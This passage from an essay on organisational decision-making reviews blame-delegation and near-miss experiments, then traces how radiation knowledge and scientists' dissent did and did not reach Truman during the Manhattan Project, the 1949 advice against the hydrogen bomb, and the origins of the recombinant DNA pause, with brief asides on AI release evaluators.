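People are much more willing to give up a decision when it will make them unpopular. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment in which groups of four divided 20 points. The fair split gave everyone 5, while the unfair split gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could choose a split or hand the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. In some versions, one of the last two players could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

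| What happened | Average punishment of the first player | Average punishment of the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |

When punishment was possible, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when nobody could punish. Under the threat of punishment, delegating also earned them more on average than choosing either split themselves. Over ten rounds, the punishers never learned to blame the first player more, and delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second. Leaving the choice to a die also reduced the first player's punishment for an unfair split, from 4.64 points to 2.98.

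Delegating a decision can shift blame even when the person who receives it has no real power over it. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) reports that first players who delegated the choice escaped some punishment even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. An evaluator is in much the same position if her chief executive lets her choose between a March and an April launch when she would have chosen neither.

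Delegation does not always shift blame. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott found that when decision-makers made an unfair choice themselves but had a spokesperson announce it, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. Delegating a choice, even one with no real alternatives, seems to shift blame better than delegating the announcement.

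The results of the card game and the blame games are easy to reconcile, because in the card game no third party lost anything or could punish anyone. Executives may therefore tend to keep the decisions they like making and pass down those likely to anger people, as Machiavelli, quoted by Bartling and Fischbacher, advised princes to do. If so, a company may offer to let its evaluators decide without trusting their knowledge. A better sign of trust is whether the evaluators also decide on the releases that everyone in the company wants.

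The punishers in these games saw exactly who had chosen what, and the players were anonymous strangers with a few francs at stake. After a harmful release, outsiders would often have to guess who had decided. That could protect an evaluator who signed, or it could get her blamed because hers is the only name they can find.

### Unwelcome news and lucky escapes

An executive can weigh a warning only if someone delivers it, but people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Psychologists call this the MUM effect. It is probably stronger at work than in the laboratory, because volunteers risk little by speaking up, while an employee's next promotion may depend on the person receiving the news.

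Surveys of hospital staff, though not experiments, offer some evidence from real workplaces. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* reports on 349 nurses, of whom 50.7% said they rarely or never reported near misses, events that could have harmed a patient but did not. Only 33% of the nurses correctly recognised what a near miss was, so fear may not be the main reason for the low reporting. A protected reporting line would do little to increase reports from people who don't recognise the events they are meant to report.

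Managers have the same difficulty. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission, depending on the version of the story, succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed clearly from that of the manager whose mission failed. Familiarity with space missions evidently did not prevent the mistake.

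Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, described in their supplement, both groups saw the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who read about the near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

This could be sensible, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it was small, though usually weak evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that the sensor fault is serious, meaning it would cause a blackout in one winter out of ten. After one winter without a blackout, that chance should fall only to about 47%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were updating their estimates in this way, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A company could therefore grow more comfortable with an unfixed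 fault over several quiet winters.

In 1988 Baron and Hershey found a closely related effect: people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the decider could not have known the outcome. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but the effect held up well when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Participants read about a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and rated the decision from −3 to 3. The average rating was 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Aiyer and colleagues did not test near misses, but their result makes it more believable that a lucky manager would get credit for good judgement.

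Later experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. False alarms also do not necessarily make people ignore the next warning. PreventionWeb describes a field study of South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. The study found no sign that the false alarm made them less willing to evacuate for the next hurricane, Fran.

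What leaders emphasise may also affect whether staff notice a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Peter Madsen's research on NASA's safety climate, which he began studying after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in 2003. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed the significance of a project, and when they stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Frontier AI companies already tell their staff that the work is significant, but a company racing to release before a rival may find it harder to put safety ahead of speed.

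## The Manhattan Project: what the deciders knew and what the scientists advised

The archive of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows that some scientists warned against bombing Japanese cities, while others advised the Secretary of War to go ahead. The usual short history, in which the scientists warned against the bombing and the politicians ignored them, is therefore only partly right. The bomb's radiation might have troubled President Harry Truman more than any of its other properties, but he was told of it only in passing, in a report on a test in New Mexico.

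### Who could speak to whom

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, spread the work over several sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago built the first reactor, Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. His policy of compartmentalisation strictly limited what scientists at one site could tell those at another. *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* (Malloy, 2012) reports that Groves usually defended the policy as a security measure but later admitted that he had also wanted the scientists to "stick to their knitting".

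The doctors and biologists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Hanford who studied what radiation does to the body knew very little about the weapon, and its designers at Los Alamos knew very little biology. Together they could have made at least a rough forecast of what the bomb would do to people who survived the blast. Few people were in a position to ask for one, among them Groves, who had access to everything, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos and was an important source of advice for officials in Washington.

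Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led the government's wartime research office, could bypass both men and write directly to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) records that in September 1944 they warned him about a global arms race and the prospect of hydrogen bombs. Seven months later Stimson told Truman that the United States could not expect to keep its monopoly for ever. His memo is among the documents that the historian Alex Wellerstein has published for *The Most Awful Responsibility*. So a technical judgement by scientists could reach the president within months, at least when everyone who passed it on thought it important.

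### What the project knew about radiation

Radiation had been part of the discussion from the start. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a uranium bomb was possible. They predicted that the wind could carry deadly radioactivity for miles and that some victims would notice nothing until it was too late. They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill many civilians. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the radioactivity might harm living things as much as the explosion.

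From August 1942 the radiologist Robert Stone ran a Health Division at the project's Chicago laboratory. To protect the staff, the division had to find out how much radiation a body can take. In its studies of people, the first symptoms and blood changes appeared at doses between 20 and 100 roentgens, the unit of exposure then in use. Animal experiments linked radiation to fatal bleeding and damaged reproductive organs, and showed that a dose too small to kill could still cause tumours. Malloy concludes that project scientists had documented most of the serious radiation injuries that Japanese doctors later saw.

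An episode after the bombing supports him. On 24 August 1945 two Health Division scientists at Oak Ridge, Paul Henshaw and Robert Coveyou, responded to a newspaper story about radiation sickness in Japan. They had no access to the victims and few details of the attack, but they correctly concluded from the wartime data that the Japanese reports were mostly trustworthy. The next morning Groves telephoned Oak Ridge, but he spoke to the head of its hospital, a surgeon with no expertise in radiation, who assured him that the deaths were probably due to ordinary burns.

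The project's leaders also had some idea why radiation might matter politically. In 1943 Conant led a study of whether to use reactor products as a weapon in their own right. Participants repeatedly compared such a weapon to poison gas, which President Roosevelt had promised not to use first. Groves wrote that he did not believe the United States would start that kind of warfare. Malloy found no evidence that anyone told Roosevelt or Stimson about the research.

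### Where the knowledge stopped

At Los Alamos, people thought of the bomb mainly as a very large blast. They were in a hurry to make it work, and blast was something they could calculate and explain. An air force planner knew at once what "Class A" damage meant for a factory or a house, but radiation had no comparable shorthand. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who estimated the bomb's effects in December 1941, left radiation out, explaining that it had "no counterpart in ordinary bombs".

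Malloy's documents show what each person passed on in the last three months:

| Date in 1945 | From and to | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Oppenheimer to Groves's deputy | Radiation lethal within about 0.6 miles and harmful within a mile; precautions for aircrew and occupying troops | Any effect on the Japanese; delayed deaths |
| 31 May | Oppenheimer to Stimson's advisory committee | Neutrons dangerous to life for at least two-thirds of a mile | Gamma rays, which reach further; fallout; delayed illness |
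| 6 June | Stimson to Truman | The committee's recommendations | Radiation altogether |
| 18 July | Groves to Stimson, who showed it to Truman | The success of the first test; radioactive material deposited over a wide area | Radiation from the explosion itself |
| 25 July | Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, to Groves | Harm from even fairly low doses; strict conditions for sending in troops | |
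| 30 July | Groves to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff | An assurance that radioactivity on the ground would do no damage | Nearly all of Warren's conditions, and his dose estimates |

Most of these omissions were probably not meant to deceive. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who helped plan the attack, later explained the common assumption: "Any person with radiation damage would have been killed with a brick first." If that had been true, a danger zone of two-thirds of a mile would have added nothing to what Stimson's committee already knew about the blast. The committee needed to hear that some people inside the zone would survive the blast and die weeks later. Physicists tended to believe that the body could repair radiation damage, and nobody in the room had studied the question.

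Wellerstein (2012), in *Who knew about radiation sickness, and when?*, accepts Malloy's account and adds that what people know is tied to what they care about. Oppenheimer filtered what reached Groves, and Groves filtered what reached the politicians. Since neither man thought radiation important, the knowledge could stop with them without either suppressing it. This explains the events of May well but those of July less well, because by then Groves had received written warnings from his own chief doctor.

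*A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (Kaplan, 2023) describes Warren's report to Groves on 21 July that dust from the New Mexico test had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. On 25 July Warren explained to Groves how troops might safely attack through an area just hit by an atomic bomb. They would need a strong, steady wind in the right direction and ideally rain. They should wait in armoured vehicles about ten miles away, then cross quickly near the edges of the destroyed area, wearing masks and following monitoring vehicles. Five days later Groves told Marshall that troops could move through immediately, "preferably by motor but on foot if desired".

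Historians differ on why. Malloy suspects ambition, wishful thinking and a habit of treating health and weapons as separate subjects, which he calls self-compartmentalisation. Kaplan calls the key sentence deceptive because it mentions danger only "on the ground", when people could also breathe the dust. Wellerstein points out that a bomb exploding high in the air may leave little lasting contamination, so Groves may have been overconfident rather than ignorant. Groves may even have been roughly right about such a bomb. But Marshall was interested in using atomic bombs on the battlefield, and he received a conclusion without the conditions it depended on. Sending him Warren's memo with the summary would have prevented that, whatever Groves's motives.

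Wellerstein and Malloy both doubt that knowing about the radiation would have stopped Truman from using the bomb. Later estimates put acute deaths from radiation at about 15 to 20% of all casualties in the two cities, or many thousands of people. Wellerstein argues that the scientists could not have given a plausible number beforehand, and that a government prepared to destroy whole cities would hardly have stopped because the toll was somewhat higher. But Malloy points out that officials were debating the target, a possible warning and the future of Japan's emperor, and argues that knowledge of a lingering, gas-like effect could have influenced those debates. This is plausible, because it would have strengthened the case Marshall made on 29 May for hitting a strictly military target to spare civilians.

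### What Truman thought he had approved

Truman may have had a larger gap in his knowledge than radiation. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein (2025) argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one major decision he did make. More likely than not, he thought Hiroshima was a military base.

Truman had his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after taking office. Groves brought a 23-page report and Stimson a three-page memo, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers.

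The misunderstanding, if there was one, arose over Kyoto. Groves's planners had put Japan's old capital high on their target list, and Stimson wanted it removed. He discussed it with Truman for the last time on 24 July, during the Potsdam conference. In his diary, Stimson gave a strategic reason for sparing the city, that destroying it might turn the Japanese towards Russia after the war. In his own entry for 25 July, Truman wrote instead that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" rather than women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein thinks Truman understood the choice between Kyoto and Hiroshima as one between a city and a military base.

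The planners described Hiroshima as an important army depot and port in the middle of an urban industrial area. That description could have encouraged the mistake, because anyone who shortened it to "an army depot" would have left out the city.

Truman may also have misunderstood the timetable. On 24 July he saw a telegram saying that the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. It did not mention the other, untested design, which would be ready at almost the same time as the first. According to Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, the president did not know that a second bomb could follow within days and had no warning of the attack on Nagasaki.

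Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the diary differently. Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank, for example, think Truman either failed to grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the target. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin give him a much more active part, arguing that he made "a real decision" by choosing among forms of diplomacy and warfare. Truman saw himself the same way. In a speech that December, he said he and Stimson had weighed the question "most prayerfully", but that the president had to decide.

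There is evidence that Truman was informed. On 6 June Stimson told him what the advisory committee had agreed, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The committee had just agreed that the target should be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. If Stimson repeated that description, Truman had heard about the houses seven weeks before he wrote of a purely military target. Stimson also shared his worries about bombing cities and killing civilians at that meeting. Truman then called a meeting on 18 June to learn the details of the campaign against Japan, according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings held at the White House* (1945).

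None of this shows that Truman connected the general description with Hiroshima. Wellerstein's reading fits the diary's wording and Truman's sudden change of course in August, but so does self-deception, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a diary. It seems fairly clear that Truman had full formal authority but little real authority. Groves later called the president's part "noninterference", and the historian Robert Norris calls it a decision not to override existing plans. Those plans would go ahead unless Truman stopped them, and he couldn't sensibly do that when he only partly understood them.

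### The committee that advised on use

Advice reached the top more easily than facts about radiation did. In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, created the Interim Committee to plan for atomic energy after the war, and its discussions soon extended to the use of the bomb. He chaired it himself, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. The other members, listed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), were:

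- James Byrnes, Truman's representative, who soon became Secretary of State
- Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy
- William Clayton, an Assistant Secretary of State
- Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton

A Scientific Panel advised them. It consisted of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur, who directed the Chicago laboratory.

Scientists were therefore very close to the decision. Groves had also set up a separate Target Committee to choose cities, and eight of the twelve people at its second meeting, held in Oppenheimer's office, were scientists (Target Committee, 1945). They knew a great deal about blast, but Malloy points out that none of them had any background in the biological effects of radiation.

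On 31 May the Interim Committee, wanting the greatest possible psychological effect, agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers and with workers' houses close around it. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on such a target and without warning, but called the final choice of target essentially a military decision.

The committee may have had little authority. Arthur Compton recalled that the use of the bomb had seemed a foregone conclusion from the beginning. Groves said the committee existed less to give advice than to show the public that the War Department had not decided alone. The committee also had a long agenda, and Lawrence seems to have spent much of the 31 May meeting on government money for research after the war. The members were choosing how to use the bomb, and nobody seems to have asked them to consider seriously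 whether to use it.

### The Franck Report and the Panel's reply

By then the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb, and some of its scientists had turned to the consequences. After Arthur Compton told them about the committee's discussions, a group under the Nobel laureate James Franck wrote a report dated 11 June. They assumed that other countries could have atomic bombs within ten years, and thought the United States would be especially vulnerable because its people and industry were crowded into a few large cities. They argued that only an international agreement could protect it, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make one much harder to reach, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it.

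Franck's group therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, the alliance fighting Germany and Japan, in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out later using it on Japan if the allies and the American public agreed, perhaps after an ultimatum. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary bombing had already burned its largest cities.

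Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save, and that unless it was used the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the report, later described feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

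But Stimson's office did respond, by asking the Scientific Panel for its view. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the Panel's answer dated 16 June, first reported that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them would weaken the American position in later talks. Others wanted immediate military use, to save American lives and because they cared more about preventing war than about banning one weapon. The Panel sided mostly with the second group. It could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

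The Panel then disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had created, although its recommendation required such competence. Whether a demonstration would end the war depended partly on physics, such as how bright the flash would be and what damage the bomb would leave, but much more on how Japan's leaders would react. The four physicists knew no more about that than other well-informed people. Stimson would have had good reason to treat their answer as an expert finding, though most of it was a political judgement outside their expertise.

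The Panel also answered a different proposal from the one Franck had made. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that Franck's group wanted to impress the allies to make arms control possible. The Panel considered a demonstration for Japan to end the war. A demonstration that did not make Japan surrender could still have impressed the allies.

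Whether a demonstration could have ended the war was harder to judge than the Panel's short sentence suggests. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider an explosion at night over Tokyo Bay. The fireball would have reached its brightest after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of that brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. A bomb over a forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have flattened and burned trees across an area about three kilometres wide. They think the forest explosion might have influenced Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities, but say nobody can know.

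The Panel accepted part of the Chicago argument. It wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite their suggestions for cooperation. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice on using the bomb and recommended that Truman mention the new weapon at the coming conference of Allied leaders at Potsdam. Truman only hinted at it there, in a brief remark.

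The only committee member recorded as dissenting was Ralph Bard, who was not a scientist. On 27 June he wrote a memo saying that Japan should have a preliminary warning, so that the United States could keep its reputation as a great humanitarian nation. Harrison sent the memo to Stimson the next day. Some evidence suggests that Bard also spoke to Truman, but Bard later denied it, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

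### The Chicago poll

In July, Farrington Daniels organised a vote among the Chicago scientists at Arthur Compton's request. He took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff one at a time. Each voter put the number of their chosen option in an envelope. Daniels counted 150 votes (*Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, 1945).

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
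| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed opportunity to surrender before full use of the weapon | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
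| 4. Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb's effects publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option is also the least clear. "A military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding the bomb over empty land or water where Japanese officers would see it, or dropping it on a military target to show what would follow. *The Manhattan Project* uses "military demonstration" in the second sense, for the combat use that the Scientific Panel recommended. "Full use" is also unclear, since it might begin with the first city bombed or only with a campaign against many cities.

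Supporters of the bombing could therefore add options 1 and 2 and correctly report that 61% favoured military use in Japan, while opponents could add options 2, 3 and 4 and correctly report that 83% favoured some kind of demonstration before any full use. It is clearer that only 15% wanted to leave the method to the military without conditions, and only 13% chose an option that ruled out military use altogether. Most voters seem to have wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender after seeing the weapon, and would have accepted its use if Japan refused.

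The poll covered one laboratory. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. The poll did not measure opinion at Los Alamos, where people were still working hard to finish the bomb.

The date of the ballot is also uncertain. The published transcription gives it as "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July was a Wednesday, since the notes of the Interim Committee (1945) for the following day are headed Thursday, 19 July. Either the weekday or the number is wrong. A vote on Thursday 12 July would have come before the successful test of 16 July, but by the 18th or 19th some of the scientists may already have heard that the bomb worked.

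### Where the petition stopped

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory whom Groves kept under surveillance, tried to reach Truman directly. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its detailed terms for Japan and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed it, and 67 people signed a version at Oak Ridge.

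At least four of the petition's signers worked in the laboratory's health section, and another directed its biology division. They were close to the radiation research that Truman had never heard about, but the petition doesn't mention radiation. Its arguments are about an arms race and the moral position of the United States. It is unclear why the signers left radiation out. Perhaps they assumed that the president already knew, or thought that such details did not belong in a petition. Even if the petition had been delivered immediately, Truman would not have learned about radiation from it.

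Truman had already left for Europe, and neither he nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. The surviving copy is in a file named partly after Harrison, so the petition probably reached Stimson's office at some point. The Interim Committee met two days after the date on the petition, with Groves, Bush, Conant, Karl Compton and Harrison present. The notes of that meeting cover research plans, a letter of congratulations to Oppenheimer and even the salaries of a future atomic energy commission, but contain no mention of the petition or the poll.

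Two later lists in the same file classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers. The lists alone don't prove this, but an employee who learned of them would have had good reason not to sign the next petition.

### Three failures and three remedies

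The project failed in three different ways, though people often combine these events into a single story of ignored scientists. Fixing one failure would have done little to fix the others.

Nobody explained to the decision-makers in Washington that radiation could cause delayed deaths, so they never weighed that risk. Giving Oppenheimer or the Scientific Panel a veto would not have helped, since they do not seem to have grasped its importance either. Stimson's committee needed a radiologist such as Stone or Warren at its meetings, and Marshall needed to see Warren's memo itself. Both would have been easy to arrange for someone who realised that information was missing, but compartmentalisation made it unlikely that anyone would.

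Franck's advice reached the deciders, and they rejected it. Historians don't know whether Stimson read the report, but the Panel described the disagreement to him, and Harrison summarised the report's basic arguments for him on 26 June. Bard's dissent reached him too. Better communication might have led the Panel to answer Franck's actual proposal, but it would not have removed the disagreement about whether ending the war quickly mattered more than a future agreement with Russia. Franck's group could have got what they wanted only if authority had been distributed differently. It is far from obvious that they should have had more of it, because they were no better placed than Stimson to predict what Japan or Russia would do.

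The Chicago scientists may have been worse placed. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, which in July showed Tokyo seeking Soviet help to end the war while rejecting unconditional surrender. The scientists almost certainly knew nothing of this top-secret material, although it bore directly on the petition's request that surrender terms be made public. The president, in turn, lacked some of what the scientists knew.

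Nobody told Truman before Hiroshima that many of the project's scientists thought an attack without clearer surrender terms was unjustified, and he had little reason to ask. Somebody held back their petition, or at least did not deliver it in time. A dissent channel with a deadline would have put it in front of him. The effect might have been small, because Stimson himself wanted to reassure Japan about its emperor and other officials had already argued for clearer terms.

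Anyone who proposes giving "the scientists" more power over the bomb also has to specify which scientists, because they disagreed. The Panel would have used it against Japan. Most of the Chicago voters apparently wanted to give Japan another chance to surrender first, and a small minority would have kept the bomb out of the war entirely. If the people who understood the weapon had made the decision, the warning or the target might have changed, but the vote gives little reason to think they would have ruled out an attack.

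### The order of August 1945

Truman took control of the bomb only after both attacks. According to Wellerstein, Truman learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians, when the mission to Nagasaki was already under way. On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that another plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and would be ready to use within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President".

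That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but the records show that he did everything he could to get the next bomb ready quickly. Wellerstein calls the order Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb.

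Under the order, no third city would be bombed unless the president approved it, whereas the bombing of Nagasaki had needed no new approval from him. He could still approve another attack. On 14 August, only hours before he received Japan's surrender, a British embassy telegram described him as considering a third atomic attack (National Security Archive, *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret*, 2017).

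## Two contrasting records: the hydrogen bomb and recombinant DNA

In 1945, scientists advised on the atomic bomb through temporary panels or through a petition that arrived too late. A year later, Congress gave scientists a permanent advisory role. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) describes how the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a nine-member General Advisory Committee to advise it on scientific and technical matters. In 1949 the committee argued unsuccessfully against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Molecular biologists had much more power in the 1970s, when they paused some of their own research on recombinant DNA and wrote the first rules for resuming it.

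### Advice against the Super

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, as fast as possible, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisers what they thought. Eight of the nine met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, chaired by Oppenheimer. He, Fermi and Conant had all helped to recommend using the atomic bomb in 1945. The General Advisory Committee (1949) asked in its report for more bomb material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use, but no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super.

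Part of the reason was technical. In the design of the time, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, another form that ignites more easily. Only a full test could show whether a given design worked, but the committee still thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Once ignition worked, adding cheap deuterium would make the bomb more powerful. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might devastate hundreds of square miles, and one delivered by ship had no technical limit on its power. Smaller versions could not be an economical alternative to ordinary atomic bombs, so the only reason to build a Super was to destroy very large areas, along with the civilians in them.

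All eight members thought it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about what the United States should promise, and explained their views in two annexes. In the majority annex, Conant, Oppenheimer and four others called for an unconditional commitment not to build the weapon. They argued that building one would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. In the minority annex, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used harsher language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they made the American commitment depend on the Soviet reply to a pledge that the president would invite other countries to join. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke its word.

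Very little in either annex depended on knowledge that only physicists had. The members were experts on whether the Super would work and how large it could be, but not on how Moscow would respond or what world opinion would tolerate. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had at least disclaimed expertise on such political questions. The committee of 1949 was better informed about them, having heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence staff. Even so, a reader could reject its advice without disputing any of its physics.

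### Truman's decision

Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent its report to Truman in November. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him together. Johnson and the military chiefs wanted the bomb, and Acheson doubted that the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did. On 31 January 1950 the three men met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and announced the same day that work on the American one would continue. In March he gave the programme the highest urgency.

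The technical advice had reached the president this time, unlike the warnings about radiation in 1945. But the committee could only advise, and the public never saw its assessment. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough to tell the public about the weapon's scale and the destruction it would cause, but Truman explained neither in his short announcement.

### A better design

The design that the committee had assessed turned out to be poor. Calculations in 1950 by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others suggested that it would need far more tritium than expected and might not burn even then. Early in 1951 Ulam and the physicist Edward Teller found a different approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before it ignites, so that the fuel burns much more readily. The United States tested a device of this kind in November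 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Teller-Ulam design removed the doubts about feasibility and tritium, but not the objection that the weapon had no upper limit on its explosive power and would mostly kill civilians. Yet Oppenheimer supported the new design in June 1951, and later testified that it was "technically sweet". Perhaps the technical doubts had mattered more to him than the annex suggested. He may also have thought that Truman had settled the question of whether to build the weapon. But his phrase suggests a simpler explanation, that physicists find it hard to oppose an elegant solution, which should worry anyone who wants builders to decide.

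Experience did not make the experts' estimates reliable either. According to minutes of the General Advisory Committee, one test yielded 14 megatons when its designers had expected between two and eight, and its fallout raised very serious problems. The test was almost certainly Castle Bravo, in March 1954.

### The price of advising

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges were mostly about his past associations with Communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. On 27 May 1954, after a hearing of about four weeks, a three-member board voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the commission confirmed the result four to one. Its majority relied on his character and associations, and said he had been entitled to his opinions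 about the bomb. Other advisers could still see that the charges had included confidential advice.

It is hard to show how much Oppenheimer's case frightened other scientists. His biographers Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argued that scientists learned to serve the government only as experts on narrow technical questions. Some evidence points the other way. Minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954) show that Rabi, who had signed the harsher annex, was chairing the committee on the day the board voted against Oppenheimer. In 1957, partly at Rabi's urging, President Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House, and its members later helped argue for a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists clearly kept giving unwelcome advice. Some may have given less of it, but historians have no record of the objections that advisers decided not to make.

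The government annulled the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm concluded that the commission had acted out of political motives, as Whitcomb (2022) reported in *Biden admin says U.S. wrongly revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954*.

### Biologists who stopped themselves

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, heard about the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* work. Fredrickson describes these events in *Asilomar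 and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, during the later controversy.

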